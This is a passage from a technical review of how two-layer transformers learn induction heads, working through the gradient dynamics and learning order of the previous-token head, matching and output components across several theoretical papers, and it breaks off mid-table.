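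A fully trained previous-token head would raise *a* to 1 and multiply the initial slope for $\beta$ by $2N-1$. So the matching memory can start learning slowly without the previous-token head, but the previous-token head can't start learning while $\beta$ is exactly zero.

### Four pairs by hand

With *N* = 4, the query sees eight positions. At the start it gives each a weight of 1/8, so the output contains all eight vectors with strength $\gamma/8$. The squared error is

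$$\Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma}{8}\Bigr)^2 + 7\Bigl(\frac{\gamma}{8}\Bigr)^2 = 1-\frac{\gamma}{4}+\frac{\gamma^2}{8}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, the downhill slope for $\gamma$ is 1/4, and the slopes for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero. If only $\gamma$ moved, it would settle at 1, where the error is 7/8. The model would then output the average of everything it had seen, which is slightly better than outputting nothing because the average contains the right label.

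With $\gamma$ held at 1, raising $\beta$ from zero to a small $\varepsilon$ raises the last label's score by $\varepsilon/7$, because that label is at position 8 and has an even mixture of positions 1 to 7. The softmax turns this into an extra attention weight of $(1/8)(7/8)(\varepsilon/7) = \varepsilon/64$. Near this point, the error falls by 2 for every unit of attention moved to the right label, so the slope for $\beta$ is 1/32, or about 0.031. The slope for $\alpha$ is still zero.

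Suppose instead that $\beta$ starts at 0.1. Raising $\alpha$ by $\varepsilon$ increases the item's share at position 8 by $(1/7)(6/7)\varepsilon$, about $0.12\varepsilon$. The second layer multiplies this by 0.1, and the rest of the calculation is nearly the same as before. The slope for $\alpha$ is about 0.0027, so the previous-token head starts growing immediately.

| $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Slope for $\gamma$ | Slope for $\beta$ | Slope for $\alpha$ |
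|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0 | very large | 0 | 0.219 | 0 |

The starting point affects which part grows fastest. In the fourth row, the matching memory starts out strong, and the previous-token head grows faster than it does. A proof can therefore train the first layer first by starting from a second layer that is already aligned. The effect is weaker with a small random start, where all three slopes are nonzero from the first step and the order appears as a difference in speed. If $\beta$ starts slightly negative, $\alpha$ moves in the wrong direction until $\beta$ becomes positive.

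These numbers also depend on the rule against self-attention. With the usual mask, the query sees itself as a ninth position, so the queried item appears twice in the average. The first slope for $\gamma$ becomes 2/9, and $\gamma$ would settle at 9/11. At that value, the slope for $\beta$ is only about 0.0086. It is this small because the item leaks more strongly into its own position (1/7) than into its label's (1/8), and most strongly into the query's (2/9), so part of the extra attention goes to the wrong places. The slope for $\alpha$ is still zero at $\beta = 0$, so the multiplication rule still holds, but the matching memory gets a much weaker first push.

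### Theorem 2 and the waiting times

Muşat and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ reaches 1/2 first, $\beta$ second and $\alpha$ last. The time for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to *N*, while the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ both grow in proportion to *N*².

While attention is nearly uniform, the slope for $\gamma$ is $(1-\gamma)/N$, because the right label makes up only $1/(2N)$ of the context average. $\gamma$ therefore reaches $1/2$ after about $0.69N$ units of time. The slope for the matching memory is smaller, of order $1/N^2$. One factor of $1/N$ comes from the leak, which is about $1/(2N)$, and the other comes from the query's attention being spread over $2N$ positions.

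The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is of a different kind. Dividing one slope by the other gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{d\beta} = \frac{\beta\,(2N-2)}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}.$$

This ratio is below 1 as long as $\beta$ is below 1 and $\alpha$ isn't negative, which is how the proof keeps $\alpha$ behind. The equation can also be solved exactly. From a zero start,

$$\alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2N-2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2}$$

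at every moment of training. For a long context this is close to $\alpha = \beta^2/2$, so $\alpha$ is only about 0.125 when $\beta$ reaches 1/2, and $\beta$ is about 1 when $\alpha$ reaches 1/2.

Substituting this into the slope for $\beta$ gives approximate times. For large *N*, $\beta$ reaches 1/2 at about 0.96*N*² and $\alpha$ at about 1.7*N*². The output memory's relative lead therefore grows with context length, but the previous-token head always takes about 1.8 times as long as the matching memory.

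The same approximation explains why the end is sudden. The speed of $\beta$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha}$, and $\alpha$ grows like $\beta^2/2$, so each speeds up the other. In this approximation, both diverge at a time of about 2.5*N*². For the first two thirds of that time, $\alpha$ is below 1/2 and $\beta$ is below about 1. Almost all the improvement in the loss comes at the very end.

Muşat and colleagues tested the scaling by training the three numbers at different values of *N*, and the times agreed with the theory. For $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they lowered the threshold from 1/2 to 0.1 to make the separation easier to see. The order is the same at both thresholds, but in the large-*N* approximation, the lower threshold raises the ratio between the two times from 1.8 to about 4.3.

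The assumption that the query refers to the last pair also slows learning of the matching memory. The first label in a sequence can attend only to its own item, so the leak there is complete, while the last label spreads its attention over all the earlier positions. With four pairs and $\gamma = 1$, the initial slope for $\beta$ is 0.031 if the query always refers to the last pair, but 0.071 if it refers to each pair equally often. Even when the query always refers to the last pair, the model still needs a full induction head, because position vectors are random and don't indicate which pair is last.

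### What an observer would see

A gap of about 0.75*N*² between $\beta$ and $\alpha$ is easy to miss. With 16 pairs and a learning rate of 1, it is roughly 190 steps. In checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, both numbers would probably be small in one checkpoint and large in the next.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a small language model, were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show in detail how induction forms. The experimenters had to retrain the model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps.

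Finer checkpoints don't settle the matter if the observer records attention weights instead of the underlying numbers. The exact relation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allows both readings to be worked out for the same run. These are the values for 16 pairs:

| Moment | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Label's attention to its item (*a*) | Query's attention to the right label (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
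| $\beta$ reaches 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| *a* reaches 1/2 | 2.96 | 3.40 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| *w* reaches 1/2 | 4.25 | 4.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

In the third row, all three numbers are at least 1/2, so an induction head exists by Muşat and colleagues' definition. Yet the query still gives the right label only 3.3% of its attention. If $\gamma$ is about 1, the loss has fallen only from 0.969 to 0.965 since the model learned to output the average.

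The attention weights also reverse the order. The previous-token head reaches half of its possible attention when the second layer's attention to the right label is still at 12%. The equations give the same order for any context of at least two pairs. The second layer's attention score depends on the first layer's copy, so it rises late even though $\beta$ starts growing earlier. A researcher who plots attention patterns would report a bottom-up order, or a simultaneous one if the checkpoints were far apart, even though the parameters grew from the top down. In this example, $\alpha$ overtakes $\beta$ at a value of about 2.25, so a parameter threshold above that value would also put the previous-token head ahead of the matching memory.

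### Reddy's model of abrupt learning

Reddy (2023) had already reduced the induction head to three parameters in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, which studied why in-context learning appears so suddenly. Muşat and colleagues point out that these parameters correspond exactly to their own. Reddy chose the parameters by hand to reproduce what the attention layers do, while Muşat and colleagues derived them from the training dynamics.

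Each of Reddy's sequences contained eight item-label pairs followed by a target item whose label the network had to name. The items were noisy examples of a fixed set of classes, and there were 32 possible labels. The network could succeed either by memorizing each class's label or by finding a matching item in the context. To encourage matching, Reddy mixed in sequences whose items came from new classes with randomly assigned labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Reddy trained all of these layers jointly by ordinary gradient descent on small batches.

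Accuracy on new classes rose in two stages. It first rose slowly, while attention in both layers looked unstructured. During this stage the network was learning that the answer is one of the eight labels in the context, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%. At the jump, each token's attention to the one before it rose in the first layer, and the target's attention to the correct label rose in the second. All six random starts gave very similar curves.

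Measured by attention scores, the two attention parts appeared together. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) also found that the induction head forms in a single learning phase, in a setting that includes Reddy's task. Both results are consistent with the matching memory starting to form earlier, since attention scores don't reveal that.

To find out what the slow stage contributes, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a minimal three-parameter version and kept the classifier trainable. The first parameter controlled attention to the previous token, the second controlled matching, and the third let the target favour labels over items in general. With the third parameter fixed at zero, the previous-token and matching scores behaved as before and the abrupt jump remained, so the network doesn't need to learn to focus on labels before it can form an induction head.

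Reddy then simplified the classifier as well, to a single number $\xi$ that measures how well its output vectors line up with the labels. Reddy calls the previous-token parameter $\beta_1$ and the matching parameter $\alpha$. In the letters used above for those two parts, the loss with *N* pairs and *L* possible labels is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\bigl(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\bigr),$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}.$$

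The term with $N-1$ penalizes confusing the right label with others in the context, and the term with $L-N$ penalizes choosing a label that isn't in the context. The same multiplication rule follows from the nesting. Both *z* and *z'* contain $\xi$ as a factor, so the match gets no gradient while $\xi$ is zero, and the previous-token parameter affects the loss only through its product with $\beta$.

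Starting from zero, $\xi$ rose slowly, and then $\beta$ and $\alpha$ rose abruptly. Reddy describes the landscape as a gentle slope that ends in a cliff, where the output layer has to move along the slope before the attention layers have a strong gradient. This supports the claim that the output memory is learned first, but it is weaker evidence about the order of the other two, which rise close together in the fast stage.

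### When the output memory has no early signal

Reddy's loss also shows when this head start disappears. At the origin, the downhill slope for $\xi$ is

$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)},$$

which is about 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs. If every possible label appears once in every sequence, then *L* = *N* and the slope is zero. Knowing that the answer is somewhere in the context is then worthless, because all the labels are. The output memory and the matching memory can lower the loss only together, and neither has a reason to move first from exactly zero.

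Reddy tested this on the minimal network by setting both *L* and *N* to 8. Only two of six runs learned the in-context solution, and the other four drifted slowly toward a worse one. The three-parameter loss reproduces both outcomes from slightly different starting points near zero. In the bad outcome, $\xi$ and $\beta$ are both negative, so attention shifts away from the correct label and the network lowers the scores of the labels it attends to. Reddy found that the full network also learned unreliably when *L* = *N*, but reliably when *L* was larger.

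Muşat and colleagues' model has no such case. Its squared loss compares the output with a label vector, so outputting the context's average always gives a lower loss than outputting zero, and $\gamma$ always has a starting slope of $1/N$. Whether the output memory takes an early lead therefore depends on whether the task and the loss function let a partial answer lower the loss. Reddy also notes that many language models share weights between the input embedding and the output layer (weight tying). This could line up $\xi$ from the start and make the slow stage unnecessary. In the four-pair example, training would then begin in the second row of the table.

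### Other routes through the network

A model trained on text can also memorize common pairs, which Muşat and colleagues' task excludes. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to cross-entropy loss and to data in which some tokens have a usual partner. The two-layer network now has 28 directions instead of 19. Training that starts within these directions provably stays within them, but only experiments show that training from other starting points moves toward them. The four directions that matter are the earlier three and one that stores the usual partners.

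The memorizing direction saturated well before the other three had moved much. After that, the slopes for the induction head are multiplied by about the share of the data that memorization gets wrong. If 30% of queries are rare tokens and common tokens always have their usual partner, that factor is about 0.3. It applies equally to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so by itself it delays the whole circuit without changing the order in which its parts are learned. When the experimenters trained only these four directions, the dynamics again closely matched those of the full network.

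A different shortcut does affect the order. The multiplication rule assumes that the previous-token head can improve the prediction only through the match. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) analyses a reduced transformer in which the first layer's output also goes straight to the prediction. The sequences come from random Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Averaged over such chains, the state just before the current one is slightly more likely than chance to come next. Attending to that state and predicting it directly therefore helps a little, so the previous-token head has a nonzero slope even when the match is at zero.

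The match still has its own signal from the running average. Early in training, the match and the previous-token head now both grow in proportion to time, but the match grows faster. Summing the leak over all positions gives the match a slope proportional to $(\log T)/T$ for a sequence of length *T*, compared with $1/T$ for the previous-token head.

Gibson and colleagues checked this explanation by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the short-range correlation but keeps the longer-range statistics. The match still grew in proportion to time *t*, but the previous-token head now grew like *t*², as it would if its only signal came through the match. The same pattern follows from $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$ in the item-label model when $\beta$ grows steadily. With the correlation left in, the previous-token head could grow without the second layer learning first.

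## Proofs that train the first attention layer first

Three papers from 2024 prove that a two-layer transformer can learn an induction head when the first attention layer trains before the second. Under the multiplication rule, the previous-token head gets no gradient while the output memory or the matching memory is zero. The proofs avoid this by starting with part of the circuit already in place. The papers differ in how much of the circuit they supply, which affects what each proof implies about learning order.

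### A task with a hidden causal graph

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study a task in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. A graph shared by all sequences specifies the parent of each position. The graph is not part of the model's input, so the model has to learn it.

Each sequence has its own random table of transition probabilities $\pi(s' \mid s)$, the chance of token $s'$ when the parent is $s$. The generator fills the positions from left to right, drawing each token from its parent's row of the table. For positions without a parent, it draws from the table's long-run frequencies $\mu_\pi$. The last token is drawn uniformly from the alphabet of *S* tokens, and the model must predict the next token under the same table.

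If the parent is always the previous position, the sequence is a Markov chain, and an induction head solves the task by finding all earlier occurrences of the current token and averaging over the tokens that followed them. If b followed a six times and c followed it twice, the head predicts b with probability 75% and c with 25% after another a. If the parent of each even position is instead the odd position before it, the sequence is a list of pairs, much like the item-label task of Muşat and colleagues. In general, the first layer has to learn to attend to the parent, which for Markov chains means learning a previous-token head.

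### Two matrices and two stages

Nichani and colleagues first trained a two-layer attention-only transformer that appends each layer's output to the residual stream. Only three blocks of weights ended up large. One made each position attend to its parent, another matched the current token with the copied parents, and the other returned the attended token as the prediction.

Their theory keeps these three blocks and holds all other weights at zero. It also sets the output block to the identity from the start and never trains it, so the model has a perfect output memory before the first step. Two matrices remain, $A^{(1)}$ for the first layer's attention and $A^{(2)}$ for the match:

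$$f = X^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(A^{(1)}\bigr)\,X\,A^{(2)\top} x_T\Bigr).$$

Each row of *X* represents one token, with a 1 in that token's column and zeros elsewhere. The inner softmax gives each position a weighted mixture of the tokens up to and including its own. $A^{(2)}$ compares these mixtures with the last token, $x_T$, and the outer softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. Multiplying by $X^\top$ adds up the weights on each token, which gives the predicted probabilities directly.

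Training starts with $A^{(1)} = 0$, so first-layer attention is uniform. The second layer starts with $A^{(2)} = \beta_0 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_0$ is a small positive number, so it already scores a copy of the current token slightly higher than a copy of any other token. The algorithm takes many gradient steps on $A^{(1)}$ alone, then many on $A^{(2)}$ alone, an order Nichani and colleagues choose in advance.

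### What the first layer's gradient measures

Row *i* of $A^{(1)}$ holds the attention scores of position *i*. The paper's Lemma 3 gives the downhill slope for this row, up to an error that shrinks as the context gets longer:

$$-\nabla_{A^{(1)}_i} L \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, J_i\, g_i,$$

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\,P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\Bigr] - 1 .$$

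$J_i$ is the derivative of the softmax. While position *i* attends evenly to the *i* positions it can see, multiplying $g_i$ by $J_i$ subtracts the average of $g_i$'s entries from each entry and divides the result by *i*.

The formula follows from tracing one small change through the model. While $\beta_0$ is tiny, the second layer attends almost evenly, and the model predicts each token in proportion to its frequency in the context. If position *i* attends a little more to position *j*, and the token at *j* equals the current token, then position *i* becomes a better match and gets slightly more attention, so the model raises the probability of the token at *i*. This improves the prediction if that token is more likely than usual to follow the current one. The ratio $\pi(s_i \mid s_j)/\mu_\pi(s_i)$ measures how much more likely it is, and $g_{ij}$ is the average of this ratio minus one.

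A chain with two states gives concrete numbers. Suppose half of the sequences come from a "sticky" chain, which repeats the last state with probability 0.9, and half from an "alternating" chain, which repeats it with probability 0.1. In both chains, each state makes up half of the sequence in the long run. In the sticky chain, a token equals its predecessor 90% of the time, and the ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In the other 10% of cases the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average is 1.64, so $g_{ij}$ for the previous position is 0.64. The same calculation for other distances gives this table:

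| Attended position | Sticky chain | Alternating chain | Average, $g_{ij}$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 back | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 back | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 3 back | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The last column is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens,

$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z}\frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)\,P(z)} - 1,$$

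which is zero when *Y* and *Z* are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. For the true parent, $g_{ij}$ is exactly this quantity, as the "1 back" row shows. For any other earlier position, Nichani and colleagues prove that $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of two mutual informations, the parent's and that position's own. In the "3 back" row, for example, 0.41 is below the average of 0.64 and 0.26, which is 0.45.

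By the data processing inequality, if *W* affects *Z* only through *Y*, then *W* can't carry more information about *Z* than *Y* does. Other earlier tokens are related to the token at *i* only through its parent, so none of them carries more information about it than the parent does. The gradient therefore increases attention to the parent faster than to any other earlier position. A position with no parent gets almost no gradient, and its attention stays close to uniform.

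This argument doesn't exclude attention to the position itself, because a token carries complete information about itself. In the example, the value for the position itself is zero only because the sticky and alternating chains cancel. The paper's assumption that the transition table is uniform on average guarantees this cancellation. If all sequences came from the sticky chain, the value for the position itself would be 0.80, against 0.64 for the previous one, and the first gradient steps would favour self-attention. Whether a previous-token head forms therefore depends on how the transition table varies between sequences.

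The slope is also weaker at late positions, as in Bietti and colleagues' calculation. At position 5 of the two-state example, the product $J_i g_i$ is 0.086 for the previous position, 0.040 for the position three back and −0.042 for the rest. At position 50, the value for the previous position is 0.012.

### The small match placed in the second layer

The slope is proportional to $\beta_0$. At $\beta_0 = 0$ it vanishes for every position and every graph, because the second layer then attends evenly no matter what the first layer has copied. A smaller positive $\beta_0$ shrinks the slope without changing its direction, so even a very weak match can identify the parent. The paper bounds the first stage at order $T^2\log T/(\eta_1\beta_0)$ steps, where $\eta_1$ is the learning rate, so halving $\beta_0$ doubles the bound.

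The proof also needs $\beta_0$ to be small because it linearizes the second layer's softmax around uniform attention. For a Markov chain, this approximation adds an error to $g_i$ of up to a constant times $T\beta_0$. Nichani and colleagues therefore require $\beta_0$ to be at most a constant times $T^{-3/2}$, which keeps the error to at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$.

At this starting point, the matching memory would grow much faster than the first layer if the algorithm didn't freeze it, because it gets its own slope from the running average. In the two-state example with *T* = 1,000 and $\beta_0 = T^{-3/2}$, or about 0.00003, the paper's gradient formulas give the matching memory a slope of about 0.003, while no entry of $A^{(1)}$ has a slope above 0.000000003. If both matrices trained together, the matching memory would start out growing about a million times faster.

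"First layer first" therefore has a narrow meaning here, because the output memory is complete before training begins and the matching memory already has the right pattern. Since $\beta_0 I$ scores the correct copy above every other, Bietti and colleagues' recall probe would give the matching memory 100% at step zero. If "learned" means a strength of at least 1/2, as for Muşat and colleagues, the order is output memory, previous-token head, matching memory. The previous-token head comes between the two second-layer parts, so this order is neither top-down nor bottom-up.

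As in the three-parameter model, the previous-token head can learn from a weak match. When it is learned after the matching memory under joint training, that is because it grows more slowly.

### What the staged proof gains

Training one matrix at a time lets Nichani and colleagues follow gradient descent to the end. After the first stage, each position with a parent puts all but a fraction of order 1/*T* of its attention on that parent. In the second stage, the match grows to a strength of order log *T* for a Markov chain. The final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times

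$$\frac{\log T}{T_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}} .$$

Here each transition probability is greater than $\gamma/S$, *c* is an unspecified positive constant, and $T_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective context length. $T_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals *T* for a Markov chain and is smaller for graphs with many branches, which provide fewer independent examples. Bietti and colleagues' three-step calculation doesn't bound the final loss.

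The guarantee can be weak in practice. If $c\gamma$ were 0.1, lengthening a Markov chain's context from a thousand tokens to a million would leave the bound unchanged, because the numerator and denominator would both double.

Bietti and colleagues' noise estimate needs a vocabulary much larger than the square of the context length, whereas Nichani and colleagues assume a context much longer than the vocabulary, so that each token recurs many times and its frequencies are easy to estimate. This second setting is closer to Bietti and colleagues' own experiments. Nichani and colleagues' proof also covers any graph with at most one parent per position, not just the case where the parent is the previous token. It shows that the trained model works on new transition tables as long as none of their probabilities is too close to zero.

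### Several parents, with the copying heads already in place

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extend the problem to tokens with several parents. A token might depend on the two before it, for instance, so the model has to find earlier places where the same two tokens occurred. Their transformer has a feed-forward layer between its two attention layers, and they divide the work into three roles:

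| Stage | Weights trained | Role | Epochs in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward layer | Selector: decides which copied tokens to compare | 2,000 |
| 2 | First attention layer | Copier: each head copies the token at one fixed distance back | 50,000 |
| 3 | Strength of the second attention layer, *a* | Classifier: attends to the positions whose selected tokens match | 5,000 |

The researchers impose this order too, which they describe as mainly a convenience for the analysis. The output memory is again complete from the start, because the second layer adds up its attention weights token by token. The matching memory splits into the selector, which determines which copies the model compares, and *a*, which determines how strongly a match attracts attention. So training starts with one piece of the matching memory, and the first attention layer comes second.

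The selector scores a set of tokens by how much information it gives about the next token, and penalizes larger sets because exact matches on them are rarer. If all tokens are equally common and independent over short windows, each extra token in the set divides the set's score by the alphabet size. With three symbols, adding a second parent raises the score only if it more than triples the chi-squared information. When each token has only one parent, the selector picks that parent, and the result reduces to the setting of Nichani and colleagues.

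The starting value of the strength *a* matters for the order of learning. It must be positive and at most of order $T^{-3/2}$, where *T* is the context length. It plays the role of $\beta_0$ and is a factor in both the selector's gradient and the first attention layer's gradient.

The other condition requires each copying head to start with a preference for its own distance. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but with at least two heads, their inequality requires every head to start with more than 98% of its attention on its assigned position. Stage 2 of the theorem therefore only has to sharpen copying that already works. In their staged simulation, the heads start at about 91%, so most of the copying is in place there too.

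Chen and colleagues also argue that the three stages should arise when all weights train together. In their theorem, the selector converges exponentially fast, the first attention layer polynomially, and *a* logarithmically. But the first two rates apply while *a* is frozen at its tiny starting value. At $a = T^{-3/2}$, the stage for the first attention layer takes time of order $T^{5/2}$. The theorem also gives *a* a slope of constant size near zero once the selector and copier are ready. Since the copying heads are nearly ready at the start, *a* should grow early in joint training and speed up the first layer, even though it reaches its final value slowly.

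### A previous-token head learned from another target

In the third proof, the first layer learns without relying on the match. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) train a small model on two targets at once. One target is the output of an induction head. The other, which the paper calls a 4-gram component, is the token two places before the last one. The tokens are numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

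The model has six parameters. One controls how sharply first-layer attention falls off with distance. As this parameter grows, each position attends more to its immediate predecessor. The other five belong to two second-layer heads, a positional head that produces the 4-gram output and a matching head that produces the induction output. Training updates the first-layer parameter alone until it converges, then updates the five second-layer parameters together.

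Wang and colleagues prove that the first-layer parameter grows without limit, which gives a perfect previous-token head. In the proof, the matching head's key and query weights are zero, so it attends evenly and its loss doesn't depend on the first layer. The entire gradient comes through the positional head, whose output weight starts small.

This works because the 4-gram target is the token at position *T* − 2, where *T* is the number of tokens in the context. The positional head starts by averaging what the first layer has copied to each position up to *T* − 1. First-layer positions attend only to earlier ones, so the target can reach this average only through position *T* − 1. Attending more to the immediate predecessor increases the target's share of the average and lowers the loss.

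The first layer learns before the match here, but from a different task. The paper's general setup starts all parameters at a small value $\sigma$, which would give the matching head some influence too. Its contribution to the first layer's gradient would contain an output weight, a key weight and a query weight, so it would be of order $\sigma^3$, while the positional head's contribution is of order $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, these are 0.000001 and 0.01, ignoring other factors. As in Gibson and colleagues' shortcut, the previous-token head can grow before the match if its output is useful in some other way.

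The second stage offers evidence about the two second-layer parts, because they train together. While the match is close to zero, the matching head attends evenly, and its output weight approaches its final value on a time scale of *T*, since the average of the context is already correlated with the target. The match grows exponentially from $\sigma$, at a rate that contains this output weight. Let $\alpha^\star$ be the weight of the 4-gram target relative to the induction target, and $w^\star$ the match's final value. Wang and colleagues prove that the match becomes useful after a time of order

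$$\frac{(1+\alpha^\star)^2\,T\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^{\star 2}} .$$

In the plotted run, $\alpha^\star = 1$, $w^\star = 0.49$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, which makes this about 77*T*. So the model learns the output memory before the matching memory even when the previous-token head is already perfect. During the long wait, the model learns the 4-gram target almost completely while the induction loss barely changes. The induction loss then drops suddenly.

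### Runs that train all layers together

In their single-parent experiments, Nichani and colleagues start both attention matrices and the output matrix at zero, without the $\beta_0$ seed. They train all three together, with 10 tokens in the alphabet and 20 positions. From this start, only the output matrix can change in the first step, but we can't infer much about the rest of training from a one-step lead.

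The experiments confirm the end state that the theory predicts. On 20 random graphs with a three-token alphabet, the first layer put an average of 84% of its attention on the true parent. A more standard transformer, with a feed-forward layer between its attention layers, learned similar attention patterns. But the plots show the weights only after training, and those weights could have grown in any order.

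Chen and colleagues trained a fuller version of their model for 10,000 epochs, updating all parameters at every step. Each token's true parents were the tokens one and two places before it. The copying heads again started with a bias toward their assigned positions, but a weaker one, with about 57% of their attention there.

The selector at first gave the most weight to the wrong pair, the tokens two and three places back. The loss fell sharply when the correct pair later overtook it. The correct pair ended with about 60% of the selector's weight, and two other sets with about 20% each. Under staged training, the correct pair dominated within a few epochs and ended with nearly all the weight.

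This joint run doesn't show which attention layer learns first, because Chen and colleagues plot the growth of *a* throughout training but show the first layer's attention weights only before and after training.

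## In-context Markov chains in a minimal model and a full transformer

Nichani and colleagues plotted their jointly trained weights only at the end of training. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) followed a transformer throughout training on the same kind of data and calculated the first two gradient steps of a much smaller model. The second layer clearly learns first in the small model, but they consider the evidence from the transformer less clear.

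### From uniform guesses to pair counts

Each token depends only on the one before it. As in Nichani and colleagues' task, every sequence has its own random table of transition probabilities, so memorizing common pairs doesn't help. All possible tables are equally likely. Each sequence is 100 tokens long, and the alphabet usually has two or three tokens.

A model can guess uniformly, or it can predict each token in proportion to its frequency in the context, which is the unigram solution. The bigram solution counts only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In the earlier example, where a was followed six times by b and twice by c, an induction head gives b a probability of 75%. The best estimate adds one to every count, because all tables are equally likely beforehand. With three tokens, this gives b a probability of 7/11, or 64%. The two estimates converge as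 the context gets longer.

The transformer had two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and relative position embeddings. Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions with the three strategies throughout training. The model quickly moved from uniform guessing to something close to the unigram solution, stayed there for a long time while the loss barely improved, and then switched abruptly to the bigram solution. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the loss dropped at different times. One-layer transformers never did much better than the unigram solution, even when trained eight times as long.

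The unigram stage needs neither of the circuit's two attention parts. Uniform attention already averages the context, so the model only has to learn to turn that average into a prediction. The first drop in the loss is therefore evidence that the model learns the output memory early. The paper's appendix links this drop to learning in the second layer, which is reasonable if that layer includes the output memory. But the drop doesn't show that the model has learned the matching memory.

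### A model with two trained parts

The minimal model leaves out the output memory. It has a matrix $W_k$ for the second-layer match and a vector *v* for the first layer's attention to positions. If the current position is *p*, the score for predicting token *i* is

$$f_i = \sum_{t=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\{x_t = i\}\sum_{s=1}^{t} v_{t-s+1}\; W_k[x_p, x_s] .$$

The inner sum is the attention that position *t* receives. It compares the current token $x_p$ with every token up to position *t*, weighting each comparison by how far that token is behind *t*. The entry $v_1$ is the weight on *t* itself, $v_2$ is the weight on the position before it, and so on. The outer sum adds this attention to the score of the token at *t*.

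If $v_2 = 1$, the rest of $v$ is zero and $W_k$ is the identity, the model counts pairs. In "c a b d a", only position 3 comes right after an "a", so "b" scores 1 and every other token scores 0. If $v_1 = 1$, the rest of $v$ is zero and every entry of $W_k$ is 1, the model counts single tokens, and "a" gets the highest score, 2.

Every entry in both parts starts at the same small number *c*. The output side is complete from the start, as in Nichani and colleagues' proof, so this model can show only whether the matching memory or the previous-token head forms first. The model also has no softmax.

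### The first step: a diagonal match and an uninformative first layer

Lemma 3.1 covers chains with two states. For the calculation, Edelman and colleagues use a margin loss, which penalizes a wrong token whenever its score comes within a set margin of the right one. They make the margin so large that every example counts, whatever the model currently predicts. With sequence length *T* and learning rate $\eta$, the leading terms after one step are

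$$W_k \approx \begin{pmatrix} c & c\\ c & c\end{pmatrix} + c\eta\,\frac{(T+1)(T+2)}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 0.045 & 0.011\\ 0.011 & 0.045\end{pmatrix},$$

$$v_j \approx c + 0.114\,c\eta\,\frac{(T-j+1)(T-j+2)}{2T} .$$

The diagonal entries of $W_k$ grow about four times as much as the others, so the second layer starts to match equal tokens. With the paper's illustrative values (*c* = 0.02, $\eta$ = 0.03 and *T* = 100), the diagonal entries rise from 0.02 to about 0.067 and the other two to about 0.032.

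Over the same step, $v_1$ rises only to about 0.023, and $v_2$ rises 98% as much. While $W_k$ is uniform, it doesn't matter which token the first layer attends to, since all tokens match equally well. The entries of *v* differ only because fewer positions can attend far back, which slightly favors the current token but doesn't single out the previous one.

The diagonal lean in $W_k$ also comes from overall token frequencies rather than from neighbouring tokens, because the leading terms treat the positions involved as far apart. An entry of $W_k$ grows when its two tokens are both common in chains where guessing by frequency works well, which happens more often when they are the same token. Unigram statistics therefore push $W_k$ in the right direction, even though they give *v* no useful direction.

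### The second step and the odd-even pattern

The diagonal lean changes what the first layer can learn, because a position now gets extra attention if the token the first layer attends to from that position equals the current token. The extra attention helps if the position's own token is likely to come next, and that likelihood depends on how far back the first layer attends.

The table gives the average benefit for each distance, calculated from the paper's setup for long sequences. The benefit is the chance that a position both matches and holds the right next token, minus half the chance that it matches, since a coin flip would be right half the time.

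| Entry | Looks back | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0 positions | 0.102 |
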